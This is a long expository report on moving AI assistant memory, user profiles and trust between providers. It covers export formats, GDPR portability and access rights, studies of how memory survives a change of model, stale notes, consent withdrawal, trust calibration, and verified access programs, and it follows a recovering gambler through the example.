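With a shared format, two providers could exchange records without a person pasting text between them. The first attempt for chatbots dates from August 2024. Inflection, the company behind the chatbot Pi, was turning towards business customers, and it worked with the Data Transfer Initiative (DTI) on a structured export so that Pi's users could take their conversations elsewhere. DTI's *An inflection point for personal AI portability* (2024) says that no other service yet had a structured import for the exported conversations.

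The Data Transfer Initiative (DTI) now has a general specification for chat histories, the AI Conversation Schema. DTI's *AI & Data Portability* describes it as covering messages, context and metadata. In *We Need to Control Personal AI Data* (Riley, 2025), DTI's director explained that conversation history was the most concrete place to start and that memory would take more complicated work.

Riley also proposes a definition of the data that should be portable. It includes what the user supplied, the assistant's replies, records of the user's activity, and data about the user from other sources if the service uses it for personalization. It excludes model weights and anything combined with other users' data. The definition doesn't clearly cover a provider's own conclusions about a user. Colin didn't supply the payday pattern, and it didn't come from another source. But one of Riley's principles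 includes any personal data used to customize the service, which would cover the pattern. OpenAI could answer that its safety summaries aren't personalization.

*Memory Belongs to the User* (Kryvoblotskyi, Stulova and Hamolia, 2026), a proposal from the Ukrainian software company MacPaw, describes Portable Memory, a way to move the notes themselves. An export is a folder of plain text files with one record per line. The 15 default record types include dated episodes, facts, documents and "core profile blocks", short entries that the receiving system should put into every prompt. A new fact supersedes an old one without erasing it. If Colin paid his sister back in August, the record of the repayment would take precedence over the record of the £6,000 debt, but both would stay in the folder. Embeddings don't need to move, because they are specific to one model and the new system can compute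 its own from the text.

The format is strictest about deletion. When a user deletes a memory, the system writes a "tombstone", a record that lists the deleted item and everything derived from it that was also deleted, such as facts and cached embeddings. The receiving system applies all tombstones before it adds anything, so an old copy of the folder can't restore a note the user deleted years ago. A provider can also sign the folder digitally so the recipient can detect changes. If the recipient trusts the signer, the signature provides most of what an attestation needs.

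The format is promising but incomplete for safety adaptations. One published example record includes a confidence value (0.7), which would suit a guess such as the payday pattern. But none of the record types named in the paper is for risk. A provider could invent a type such as "relapse risk", and every compliant system would have to preserve those records exactly, even if it can't interpret them. The records could then transfer intact without affecting any answers. A note about addiction in the core profile would instead go into every prompt, whether or not it was relevant.

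MacPaw wrote both reference implementations, in Python and Swift, and so far only its own product uses the format. Kryvoblotskyi and colleagues acknowledge that adoption is unproven. They supply adapters for ChatGPT exports and Claude's memory files, so users wouldn't need OpenAI's or Anthropic's cooperation to convert what they can already download. Portable Memory, Portable Agent Memory and Portable AI Memory are three separate, competing formats, and a fourth is in draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many internet standards.

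### Two rights under the GDPR

Article 20 of the GDPR lets people obtain the personal data they have provided to a company, in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format, and pass it to another company. They can have the first company send it directly where that is technically feasible. The right covers only data that the company processes by automated means and based on the person's consent or a contract with them. The company has a month to respond, or up to three for complex requests, and normally can't charge.

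The main difficulty is what counts as data the user "provided". In guidelines from 2017, the EU's data protection authorities included observed data, such as a search history, location records or the heart rate from a fitness tracker. They excluded inferred data, such as the outcome of an assessment of a user's health or a profile created for risk management, like a credit score. A chatbot's estimate that someone is at risk of self-harm closely resembles both kinds of inferred data. Safety summaries may also fall outside Article 20 because a provider would probably justify them by its legitimate interest in preventing harm, not by consent or contract.

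The guidelines predate AI memory, and it isn't obvious how they apply to notes that a language model writes. Most of the ChatGPT memories that Dash and colleagues collected restate what the user wrote, so they are presumably "provided", even though a model chose the wording. The rest are inferences of varying quality. A company that applied the 2017 distinction strictly would have to sort its notes one by one, and handing over all of them would be much less work.

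Article 20 also doesn't require the new provider to accept any data, and according to the GDPR's preamble, companies don't have to maintain technically compatible systems. This is consistent with the current tools, since all four providers let users export data but support for importing it is patchy. Direct transfer between providers is still rare, although the law requires it where feasible. The Data Transfer Initiative doubts that technical difficulty still explains this.

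The right of access in Article 15 is broader, covering all the personal data that a company holds about someone. Guidelines that the authorities adopted in 2023 explicitly include inferred data, such as the results of an algorithm or a health assessment. But the person gets a less useful copy. If they ask electronically, the company must answer in a commonly used electronic form, which can be a PDF. It doesn't have to send the copy to anyone else, and it can withhold parts that would harm other people's rights or reveal trade secrets.

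The access right may also weaken for people who are switching providers. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed letting companies refuse requests that abuse the right for purposes other than data protection. A provider might argue that getting a better start with a competitor is such a purpose.

### Stricter rules for health data

Under Article 9 of the GDPR, a company may not process health data unless an exception applies, and a contract with the user isn't one. For a consumer chatbot, the realistic exception is explicit consent. Gambling disorder is a recognized diagnosis, so Colin's new provider would almost certainly need his explicit consent before it stored a note about his addiction. It is debatable whether clicking a button marked "Add to memory" is explicit enough. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that information gets the same protection even if it reveals something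 sensitive only indirectly, so a provider can't avoid the rule by storing an inference instead of a diagnosis.

In the United States, the federal medical privacy law covers doctors, hospitals, insurers and their contractors, but not ordinary consumer chats. The law affects ChatGPT for Healthcare, where OpenAI leaves the improved memory off by default and tells customers who turn it on not to enter patient information. Washington State's My Health My Data Act of 2023 applies to consumer apps and covers health information that a company infers from other data. It generally requires separate consent before the company shares any health information. A direct transfer between two AI providers would have to meet that requirement.

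### Laws on competition and switching

The EU's Digital Markets Act gives users stronger portability rights, but only for services run by "gatekeepers", very large companies that the Commission has designated. A gatekeeper must give users free, continuous, real-time access to the data they provided or generated through the service, and must let them authorize another company to collect it. The Act lists virtual assistants among the services it can cover, but the Commission had not designated any chatbot by March 2026. The Data Transfer Initiative reported that month that the Open Markets Institute and others were calling for it to do so. Google and Meta are gatekeepers for other services, such as Google Search and WhatsApp, but those duties don't automatically extend to Gemini or Meta AI. Even a designated chatbot might not have to hand over its conclusions about users, because the Act's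 wording fits observed data better than inferred data.

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, adds little. It entitles people to the data their connected devices generate, and it covers a virtual assistant only as far as the assistant interacts with such a device, for instance by dimming the lights. It excludes inferences drawn from the data. The Act also makes it easier for customers to switch cloud services, but it is unclear whether a chatbot subscription counts as a cloud service.

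Utah's Digital Choice Act, passed in 2025, requires social media companies to let users move their personal data, including their network of contacts, and to connect with other services. Its portability duties don't cover AI assistants, but the Data Transfer Initiative reports similar bills in several other states and expects lawmakers to start considering portability and AI together. California's privacy law goes further than Article 20 in one respect. It counts the inferences a company draws to build a consumer's profile as personal information, and the state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that consumers can ask for them.

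### What Colin could demand

Colin lives in Britain, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, including Articles 15 and 20. The Digital Markets Act and the Data Act don't apply there.

| What the old provider holds | Machine-readable copy (Article 20) | Copy to read (Article 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Addiction and self-exclusion, as he described them | Yes | Yes |
| The £6,000 he owes his sister | Yes, with limits on using her data | Yes |
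| Requests about football odds and excuses | Yes | Yes |
| The times of his conversations | Yes, as observed data | Yes |
| The payday pattern | Probably not | Yes, perhaps after a medical opinion |
| An estimate that he is an adult | Probably not, though a birth date he typed in counts | Yes |
| His habit of checking purchases with the assistant | The messages, but no conclusion drawn from them | Yes, if the provider recorded one |

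Colin's sister has rights too. Under the 2017 guidelines, the new provider could keep the note about the debt for his own use, but it couldn't use the note to build a profile of her.

The medical opinion comes from an unusual rule in British law. A company that isn't a health professional generally may not release health data in answer to an access request until a suitable health professional has advised that seeing it would be unlikely to cause serious harm. The rule exempts information the person already knows. Colin knows about his addiction, but not that his worst days follow payday. If that inference counts as health data, his old provider might have to consult his doctor before showing it to him. Lawmakers presumably had psychiatric files in mind, and it is uncertain how the rule applies to a chatbot's notes.

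If the request succeeds, Colin will probably receive the payday pattern as a line in a long document, a month or more after he asked. No law obliges his old provider to send the pattern to the new one. He can type it in himself, and because he would then be the one supplying it, any later provider would have to include it in a machine-readable export.

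## Does a learned user model still work in a different AI?

Even if all of Colin's notes reach his new assistant, its model has to answer from notes it didn't write, and its memory system has to update them without having seen his old conversations. Several research groups tested these problems in 2026. The two main studies used invented people and mostly small models, and none of the experiments transferred a safety fact such as an addiction.

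### One model reading another's notes

Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, gave the same 48 scripted histories to two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Both are much smaller than the models behind the big assistants. Each history came with 160 questions about facts, contradictions and changes over time. The answers were random codes that no model could guess or have learned in training, so software could score them exactly.

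Goyal and Ray stored each history in four formats:

- the full transcript, which the model reads from beginning to end for every question
- the transcript cut into chunks, from which a search picks the eight closest to the question
- notes, which are prose summaries that a model writes under a size limit
- fixed-schema records, where a model fills in values under set headings, such as a project's deadline

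The transcript formats keep the original words, whichever model reads them. Notes and records depend on the model that wrote them. To measure what a change of model costs, Goyal and Ray take the new reader's accuracy on the memory it inherited and divide it by its accuracy on memory that it wrote itself from the same history:

$$\text{retained performance} = \frac{\text{accuracy on inherited memory} - \text{chance}}{\text{accuracy on own memory} - \text{chance}}$$

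A value of 1 means the handover caused no loss of accuracy. The answers are random codes, so chance accuracy is practically zero and the formula reduces to a model's accuracy with the other model's notes divided by its accuracy with its own. Qwen reading Llama's notes scores 0.339 / 0.472 = 0.72, a loss of more than a quarter. Llama reading Qwen's notes scores 0.475 / 0.376 = 1.26, which means Llama did better with Qwen's notes than with its own.

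| Format | Reader | Accuracy on own memory | Accuracy on inherited memory | Retained performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Qwen | 47.2% | 33.9% | 0.72 |
| Notes | Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% | 1.26 |
| Fixed-schema records | Qwen | 98.8% | 98.8% | 1.00 |
| Fixed-schema records | Llama | 84.6% | 84.5% | 1.00 |

Qwen takes better notes than Llama. In a trial run, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the evidence that the questions needed, while Llama's kept 64.5% and took up more space. Goyal and Ray had predicted an average loss of more than five points over the two directions of transfer. They didn't find one, because a large loss in one direction and a large gain in the other cancelled out.

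A person who switches providers therefore depends on how good the old model's notes are. The new assistant falls furthest short of what it could have done when the person moves from a weak assistant to a strong one, which is presumably the more common direction. Moving from a strong assistant to a weak one works better, but Llama still got more than half of the questions wrong.

These losses may not be typical of safety facts. A random code is the kind of detail that a summary drops, whereas almost any summary would keep "Colin has a gambling addiction", though it might omit the date of his last bet. The experiment also allowed up to 128 kibibytes of notes, more than ten times the 2,048 tokens that Jiang and colleagues allowed in the system described earlier. A smaller limit would presumably cause more losses.

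Fixed-schema records barely changed because the models had little freedom in writing them. Both models used the same headings and reading rules, and a deadline is the same date whichever model copies it. This is a decent argument for structured safety records, but the experiment favored them. Goyal and Ray built the schema from the event fields of the scripted histories, so the facts in the questions already had headings. An allergy or a medication would fit easily under a heading, but the payday pattern would need one that somebody had thought of in advance.

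### Most of the loss happens at writing

To find out where the notes failed, Goyal and Ray first gave the reader the exact notes that contained the answer, which rules out a failed search, and then the original event, which also rules out bad note-taking. When readers used the notes normally, they got 58.4% of the questions wrong on average. The search accounted for 3.6 of those percentage points and the writing of the notes for 46.7. The other 8.1 came from questions that readers got wrong even with the original event.

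When Qwen rewrote Llama's notes in its own words, accuracy fell by about a point. Rewording didn't help because the problem was missing content, not unfamiliar style. *Rosetta Memory* (2026) proposes a more elaborate translation that uses two trained language models. One adapts the memory when it is written, and the other adapts it for whichever model will read it. A new provider could run the second model without the old provider's help, but it can't supply facts that the old provider's model left out.

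Goyal and Ray also tried to repair the inherited notes. Their main target was 90% of the accuracy that the new model gets from memory built for it directly from the history. Working from the old notes alone, neither model reached the target for any of the 48 histories. With the original history to work from, Qwen reached it for 34 of them, at a median cost of $0.76. Llama reached it for none, because it hit its output limit before it had finished rewriting. (A larger limit might have changed that.)

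This favours moving the archive of old chats, which Gemini can import, over moving a summary. An archive gives the new provider a chance to recover what the old model left out, but it is worse for privacy.

What a model should record also depends on the user. *Personalize-then-Store* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) simulated 20 users with different long-term interests. One might return to recipes for months and ask about travel only in passing, while another did the opposite. Memory systems that apply one rule to everybody waste limited space on passing questions and lose things the user needs later. Skipping the passing conversations helped a lot when the system was told exactly which ones they were, but only slightly when it had to identify them itself. Such a filter could easily discard a safety fact, such as an eating disorder that someone mentions once, in a passing question about a recipe.

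A short test can catch a bad import. Goyal and Ray found that a model's score on 20 questions predicted its score on the other 140 to within about ten points on average, which is accurate enough to detect a serious failure. Colin could run a smaller test himself by asking the new assistant what it knows about his debts and his self-exclusion, but he couldn't check the payday pattern this way.

### Keeping the profile current after the move

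A risk profile that is correct when a user changes providers can become wrong months later. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemShift*, studied what happens to stored conclusions when something changes. For the main test, they generated 20 artificial people, each with twelve months of e-mails, chats, calendar entries, contacts, tasks and notes. A memory derives 48 items per person from these records. Most are plain facts, such as an employer or a due date, but six follow from the person's own definitions. For example, a person might define an "important contact" as anyone who came to at least five one-off meetings in the last 90 days.

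The benchmark then applies five kinds of change, which the researchers call shifts. In three of them, a record changes, someone deletes a record, or the person redefines a term. In the other two, which affect the memory itself, a different model takes over writing it or the person exports it to another product.

To stay correct, a memory has to detect that an item is out of date and then work out the right new value. Xu and colleagues measure the two steps separately. Their *Update* score is the share of changed items that the system gets right afterwards:

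$$\text{Update} = (1 - m)\,r + m\,a$$

Here $m$ is the share of changed items that the memory failed to mark as out of date, $r$ is the share of marked and recalculated items that are correct, and $a$ is the share of unmarked items that are correct anyway. An unmarked item can be correct if the memory happened to rewrite it when new records arrived.

In the six definition items, the person changes what a term means. With the small model Qwen3.5-9B doing the writing, a memory without change detection then has $m = 1$ and $a = 0.075$, so its Update is 7.5%. Adding detection lowers $m$ to 0.003, but the model recalculates only 6.7% of the values correctly ($r = 0.067$), so Update is about $0.997 \times 0.067$, or 6.7%. The two memories score about equally badly but need different repairs. When ordinary software, instead of the model, applied the person's definition to the records, $r$ rose to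 1 and Update to 99.7%. The 99.7% is a ceiling because the software ran the same rules that generated the correct answers.

A risk profile is more like these definition items than the plain facts. The system can copy a fact such as "has an allergy to penicillin", but "at high risk of relapse" is a conclusion from many records, and it should follow some rule, such as whether Colin has placed a bet in the last year. With detection in place, Qwen correctly recalculated 68% to 89% of the changed plain facts, depending on the kind of change, but at most about 16% of the changed definition items.

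Much stronger models do better if they have the relevant records. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 50.0% of the changed definition items right when it had a selection of the records and 91.8% when it had all the relevant ones. Qwen stayed at about 7% even with all the relevant records. The assistants people use are much closer to Sonnet than to Qwen, so missing records are likely to be the bigger problem when a user switches providers.

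Changing the model alone caused few errors when the records stayed available. Across three switches, to a model of the same size, a larger one and a smaller one, the new model recalculated 2,446 items that had been right before. It got 41 wrong, including 32 definition items. Goyal and Ray's readers did much worse because they had only the notes.

### Exporting the change-tracking keys

In the reference memory that Xu and colleagues built, each item has a key that records how many events each of the item's sources has produced, which version of the definition applied and which model wrote the value. When any of these changes, the memory marks the item as out of date and recalculates it.

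The researchers exported this memory in the Portable Memory format, with an extension that carries the keys, and imported it into a second program of their own. With the keys, the imported memory performed exactly like the original. Without them, it detected no later changes. As Xu and colleagues acknowledge, both results follow from the design, since the two programs share a data model and use the keys to detect changes. Nobody has tried such a transfer between two companies with different systems. But the experiment does show that an export needs the keys, which are easy to leave out because copies with and without them look identical on the day of the import.

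Suppose Colin's old provider exports "high risk of gambling relapse" as a bare sentence. He recovers, and two years later many of the new provider's records show it, but nothing connects them to that sentence. The new system may well write a new note when he mentions his recovery, but if its memory only adds notes, the old one remains and a model may retrieve either. With a key linking the sentence to the relevant records, the new evidence would mark it as out of date. To replace it with a correct one, the system would also need the rule behind "high risk" and enough records to apply it. The same problem arises if the exported sentence is "low risk of gambling relapse" and Colin then relapses.

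Xu and colleagues also tested a narrower key, which tracks only the record groups that the model cited when it wrote the item. It missed 16.9% of changed items after ordinary changes to the records and 32.4% after a redefinition, mostly because the relevant records were added later, so the item couldn't have cited them. If Colin's risk note cites his conversations from last winter, a remark about his recovery in June wouldn't mark the note as out of date. The broader key avoids this problem by marking almost everything as out of date, including more than 99% of the unchanged items, so in practice it recalculates the whole memory again and again.

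Recovery also depends partly on time. A person can go from ten months without a bet to twelve without any record changing. Neither key tracks time, so this change goes undetected unless some other record arrives, as one usually did in the experiment. An expiry date on the note would be simpler, but the note would then expire whether or not the person had recovered.

The pasted summaries that Claude and Gemini accept contain no keys. Xu and colleagues rate the memories of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as lacking complete keys even when the user doesn't switch providers, though they rely partly on indirect evidence and have low confidence in the Gemini rating. ChatGPT presumably still catches some outdated notes when it rewrites its memory in the background.

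### Having the new fact and not using it

An assistant can have new information and still behave as if nothing had changed. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one obsolete without contradicting it. For example, a user who cycles to work every day mentions months later that they have broken a leg. Each scenario has three questions. The first is direct ("Does the user still cycle to work?"), the second assumes the old fact is still true ("Can you plan maintenance for the bike I ride every day?"), and the third doesn't mention the fact but has an answer that depends on it ("Can you suggest a commute for this week?").

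Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the existing systems, got 55.2% right overall, and GPT-5.4 got 15.7%. Both date from early 2026, and the current models have probably improved. When the later remark concerned the same subject as the earlier one, such as a new lease in another city, Gemini answered 92% of the direct questions correctly. But it passed only 30% of the questions that took the outdated assumption for granted, and went along with the assumption in most of them. When the change was indirect, as with the broken leg, it passed 14%.

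The questions with a false assumption are the most worrying for safety. A man who has started betting again has a motive to write "now that I've stopped gambling, can you explain how these odds work?" If an earlier conversation contained signs of the relapse, a careful assistant would act on them, but most systems in this test would have accepted his claim that he had stopped.

Adding a separate memory system mostly didn't help. In the best existing one, a search found the new evidence for about three quarters of the direct questions, yet more than half of those answers were still wrong. The system had rarely retired the old note, flagging it for an update only 3.3% of the time when new evidence came in and the note was among the closest matches. Chao and colleagues then built a prototype that checks which older notes still hold as each new remark arrives. With GPT-4o-mini, now a weak model,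 it raised the score from 8.7% to 68.0%. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) reports a further repair step, between the stored information and the draft answer, that raised a score on the same benchmark from 0.686 to 0.736.

These gains come from the receiving system. An export can include dates and keys, but the new provider has to build the software that determines whether an assistant stops or resumes treating Colin as a gambler.

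### Withdrawing consent

A user may also want to remove part of the profile. Xu and colleagues ran a small test with five of their artificial people, in which they withdrew one AI agent's permission to use part of the person's data and then asked questions it should no longer have answered. A memory without keys answered 94.8% of these questions. A memory with keys answered 63.0% of them and also refused 36.0% of the questions it was allowed to answer, though both figures for this memory are very uncertain because the test covered only five people. A system that stores no conclusions and instead searches the permitted records for each question leaked answers to 3.2% of the questions it should have refused.

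Stored conclusions leak information because they remain after the records they came from are gone. The version with keys was meant to prevent this by blocking every item for which the model had read any forbidden record. But a model reads many records that don't affect an item's value and can miss some that do, so this method blocks some items unnecessarily and can let through others that should be blocked.

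Colin might tell his new provider to stop using anything he has said about gambling. A filter could find the note that mentions his addiction. It would be more likely to miss "prefers to discuss purchases over £50 first", which came from the same conversations but doesn't mention gambling. If that note has already gone to a third company, his request would have to be passed on to that company too, and no experiment here tested whether this works.

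### User models made of numbers

Some systems store what they learn about a user as numbers rather than as text or records. These numbers are much harder to move because they have meaning only inside one particular model.

Embeddings, the vectors a system uses to find related notes, are the easy case. Goyal and Ray replaced version 1.0 of an embedding model with version 1.5. Both versions produce vectors of 1,024 numbers, so a database can store old and new ones together without an error. Recomputing all the vectors from the stored text raised accuracy by 11.9 points, while recomputing half of them raised it by only 5.0. Recomputing cost about one cent per history, so there is little reason to export embeddings.

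A soft prompt also consists of vectors, but there is no text to recompute it from. It is a short string of numbers, placed in front of the user's input, that training has tuned until the model's output suits that user. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Start Over*, trained one for each of tens of thousands of people, to predict things like the stars they would give a film. They then trained a small network to translate the soft prompts for a different model:

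$$p'_u = \Phi_\theta(p_u)$$

In this formula, $p_u$ is user $u$'s old soft prompt, $p'_u$ is the new one and $\Phi_\theta$ is the translator. Translating prompts from a Llama model with one billion parameters to one with three billion worked slightly better than training new prompts from scratch. The typical error on Amazon ratings was 0.91 stars with translated prompts, 0.94 with prompts trained from scratch and 1.24 with random ones. But training the translator requires many users' old soft prompts, records of what those users did, and access to the inside of the new model. A company replacing its own model has all of these, while two competitors would have to pool them.

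Phones are the likeliest home for a third kind, the personal adapter. The phone keeps the main model's weights $W$ fixed and trains a small addition, so that the layer in use becomes

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two narrow matrices. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the whole adapter takes up about 35 megabytes. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Heirloom*, examined what happens to it when the main model changes. Qwen's move to a new generation altered the number and type of layers and enlarged the vocabulary, so the old adapter didn't fit at all. Starting again with a non-personal adapter cost 12 to 15 points of accuracy at guessing which tags a person would give a film. The adapter did load after a minor update that kept the same structure, but accuracy still fell by 7.2 points, and 23% of the answers that had been right became wrong.

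Their solution uses the old personal model as a teacher. It looks at film descriptions stored on the phone, without the user's tags, and gives a probability for each of 15 possible tags. The phone then trains a new adapter to give the same probabilities by minimizing

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\sum_{\ell} p_T(\ell \mid x)\,\log\frac{p_T(\ell \mid x)}{p_S(\ell \mid x)}$$

where $x$ runs over the $n$ descriptions, $\ell$ runs over the tags, and $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the probabilities from the old and the new model. The sum is zero when the two agree completely. Across three changes of model generation, this kept accuracy at its old level. On one phone it took 38 minutes and a fifth of the battery.

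The method requires the old and new models to be stored on the same phone, though they don't have to be in memory at the same time. If the models belonged to different companies, the old provider would have to let the new one query the user's personal model hundreds of times, and it has little reason to give a competitor that access. The prompts that Anthropic and Google supply are a crude version of this method, with a single query and an answer in plain English.

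The plain-English summary has an advantage for safety because Colin can delete the line about his sister before he pastes it. He couldn't find that information in an adapter's 35 megabytes of weights, and copying the adapter would also copy the old model's mistakes about him. Chen and colleagues also point out that an adapter still holds information learned from the user's choices after the phone has deleted those choices.

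A per-user reward model, which takes a finished answer and predicts how much the user would like it, would be easier to move in one respect. Because it works on text, it could in principle score answers from any company's assistant, though perhaps less accurately if their style differs from that of the answers it was trained on. But it learns what the user likes, and on a bad night Colin might rate a list of betting sites above a reminder that he has excluded himself from them. A reward model trained on such ratings would carry that preference to the new assistant.

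Providers may not need to move weights. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) studies a network that produces a user's adapter directly, without separate training for each person. A provider with such a network for its own model could presumably feed it the user's exported text and get an adapter that fits that model.

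## Should trust carry over to a new provider?

Two kinds of trust build up as a person uses an assistant. The user learns how far to rely on its answers, and the provider may relax some of its rules after checking the user's identity or age. A user who switches providers brings habits of reliance formed with the old assistant to a new one that may be less reliable, and the new provider knows nothing about the user, including what the old provider had already checked.

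### The user's trust in the AI

Trust is calibrated when it matches a system's reliability. When it doesn't match, *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) calls the result misuse if people rely on a system in situations it can't handle, and disuse if they reject help it could have given. Colin's old assistant often gets interest calculations wrong, so accepting them would be misuse, while redoing by hand the sums that a new assistant gets right would be disuse.

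Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, describe calibration as an exact match between a user's trust in a system and its real performance. The match is specific to one person and one system, so changing the system can break it. Matching the overall level of trust isn't enough, because the user also has to know which answers to check.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested what happens when that knowledge goes out of date. They hired online workers to play a game with an AI named Marvin. In each round, workers saw a box-like object, which Marvin classified as defective or not. They could accept Marvin's answer, which earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong, or press "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. The researchers assigned the defects at random, so nobody could get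 better at spotting them. But Marvin's errors followed a pattern that workers could learn, such as always being wrong about blue squares.

Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Workers did better when the update only removed old errors, but when it also introduced new ones, they did worse than with no update because they had to learn a new pattern of errors.

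An invented example with the same payoffs shows how large the effect can be. Suppose there are 100 objects, 20 of them blue squares, and the old Marvin is wrong about exactly those 20. An experienced worker computes the answers for the blue squares and accepts Marvin's other 80 answers, which earns $3.20. The new Marvin makes only 15 errors, but none involve blue squares. The worker still computes the answers for the blue squares and now accepts 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones, which earns $2.60 − $2.40 = $0.20.

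| Worker's habit | Old Marvin (80%) | New Marvin (85%), errors only on blue squares | New Marvin (85%), errors only elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | $0.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Computes the blue squares | $3.20 | $3.20 | $0.20 |
| Knows exactly where this version errs | $3.20 | $3.40 | $3.40 |

With the errors in new places, the experienced worker earns less than a newcomer who accepts everything.

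Bansal and colleagues measure this kind of disruption with a compatibility score, the share of the old system's right answers that the new system also gets right:

$$C(h_1, h_2) = \frac{\sum_x A(x, h_1(x))\,A(x, h_2(x))}{\sum_x A(x, h_1(x))}$$

Here $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the old and new systems, and $A$ is 1 if a system's answer for item $x$ is right and 0 if wrong. In the example, the score is 65/80, or 0.81. The researchers also trained pairs of models to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, giving the second model in each pair far more training data. The second model always performed better overall, but the scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. At 0.40, the new model is wrong in 60% of the cases the old one got right.

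A developer can reduce the problem during training by adding an extra penalty for new errors:

$$L_c = L + \lambda_c\,D$$

$L$ is the usual training loss, $D$ is the loss on examples that the old model got right, and $\lambda_c$ sets how much those examples count. In the researchers' tests, training this way made the new model somewhat more compatible with the old one and reduced accuracy only slightly. The method is sensible for a company updating its own model. A competitor would need the old model's answers to thousands of questions, and its new customers come from several assistants, so it can't match what all those customers have learned.

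These were simple models, and a chatbot's mistakes follow a less regular pattern than Marvin's. Users probably learn less about when a chatbot will be wrong, so they have less to lose when they switch providers. Two companies' assistants may also share many weaknesses, since both learned from much of the same public text, but they probably don't share all of them.

### Users carry some trust over anyway

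People bring earlier expectations to a new system. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 participants worked with one simulated AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images, and its accuracy differed between the tasks. For every 10 points higher that participants rated the AI's accuracy at the end of one task, they expected 3 to 4 points more at the start of the next. They then corrected their beliefs at about half the rate that probability theory implies for the evidence they saw.

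That experiment involved a single AI, but distrust also spreads from one AI to another. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people generalized an AI's error to other AIs more than they generalized a person's error to other people. *Algorithmic Transference* reports the same result for AI used by governments, based on 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants. Its explanation is that people see AI systems as more alike than humans are.

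This is compatible with *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review by Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), which concludes that trust in AI differs from system to system. A person can trust one assistant more than another and still think less of both after one of them fails. Someone who switches because the old assistant gave dangerous advice may therefore be too suspicious of a better one. Colin is switching because his employer pays, so he is more likely to trust the new assistant too much. The evidence for excessive trust is weaker, since Biswas and colleagues tested only one AI.

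People can quickly relearn how much to trust an assistant if they find out each time whether it was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants discussed a series of questions with an assistant. When they disagreed with a helpful assistant, it changed their minds 80% of the time on the first question and 95% on the fourth. For an assistant with a mixed record, the rate fell from 77% to 54%. An unhelpful assistant changed their minds in 56% of disagreements on the first question and still did so in 35% on the fourth, after three rounds of feedback. Most users get much less feedback than this, and Colin may not discover a wrong interest calculation until the bill arrives.

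Participants' reliability ratings broadly matched their behavior. They rated the unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7, clearly lower than the mixed one (3.9) or the helpful one (4.1). The mixed and helpful assistants received similar ratings, even though the helpful one was far more persuasive by the fourth question. A profile that recorded users' stated trust in an assistant would show that they distrust a bad one, but it could miss smaller differences that still affect what they accept.

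### Which parts of reliance could move

A new provider could use information about the user that applies to any assistant. Expertise is the clearest case, because an accountant will spot a wrong interest calculation whichever model made it. A user's habit of accepting answers unchecked might also be worth passing on. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), people who are less inclined to effortful thinking are more likely to rely on AI too much.

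A record of behavior would be more useful than a personality score. Biswas and colleagues found that people with a general tendency to trust automation expected more from the AI at the start. But *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which that tendency didn't predict how much people relied on AI. A note that the user "pasted three calculations into a budget without checking them" is better evidence than "trusting by nature", and the user can dispute it. The new assistant could then ask for the user's own estimate first or point out which figure to check.

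Information about where the old assistant fails should not transfer to the new provider, or should at least be labeled with the old assistant's name. If Colin's profile records only that he double-checks interest calculations, it won't show whether he is careful in general or had learned that the old assistant was weak at them. The new assistant may be good at interest calculations but bad at talking him out of a bet at one in the morning. Needless checking would take him a few minutes, but he could lose his savings if he wrongly trusted the assistant about the bet. The new provider has to supply the warnings about its own model's errors, because only it can test for them.

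### Verified access to restricted help

Daybreak, OpenAI's program for cybersecurity professionals, started in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individual applicants show a government ID and go through a know-your-customer check like those at banks.

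They also need a paid plan, stricter account security and a physical security key whose secret nobody can copy to another device. OpenAI can withdraw the approval if a user turns off the stricter security. Even within OpenAI, approval for one model doesn't automatically cover a stronger one. The Blue tier reduces refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but reducing them from Astra, OpenAI's strongest line, currently requires the Red tier.

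According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 and the publicly available Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit help in risky areas. Security teams apply for access to Mythos through the Cyber Verification Program, and biologists apply through a similar program for the life sciences.

Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a security team applies by submitting details of the organization and the applicant, describing its work and confirming that it has the required security controls. Anthropic aims to answer within seven business days. It may refuse applicants whose main work isn't defensive or whose identity it can't confirm, and it is more cautious with those who mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. Individuals can get only the lowest of the three tiers, and Anthropic and the US government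 jointly review applicants for the highest. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw any approval.

These approvals carry over very little, even within one company. Approval covers a single organization account, according to Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), a notice sent to a successful applicant in September. A team with several accounts has to apply for each. But an approved customer can link accounts on Google's, Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services and use the access there, since the model is still Claude and Anthropic made the approval decision.

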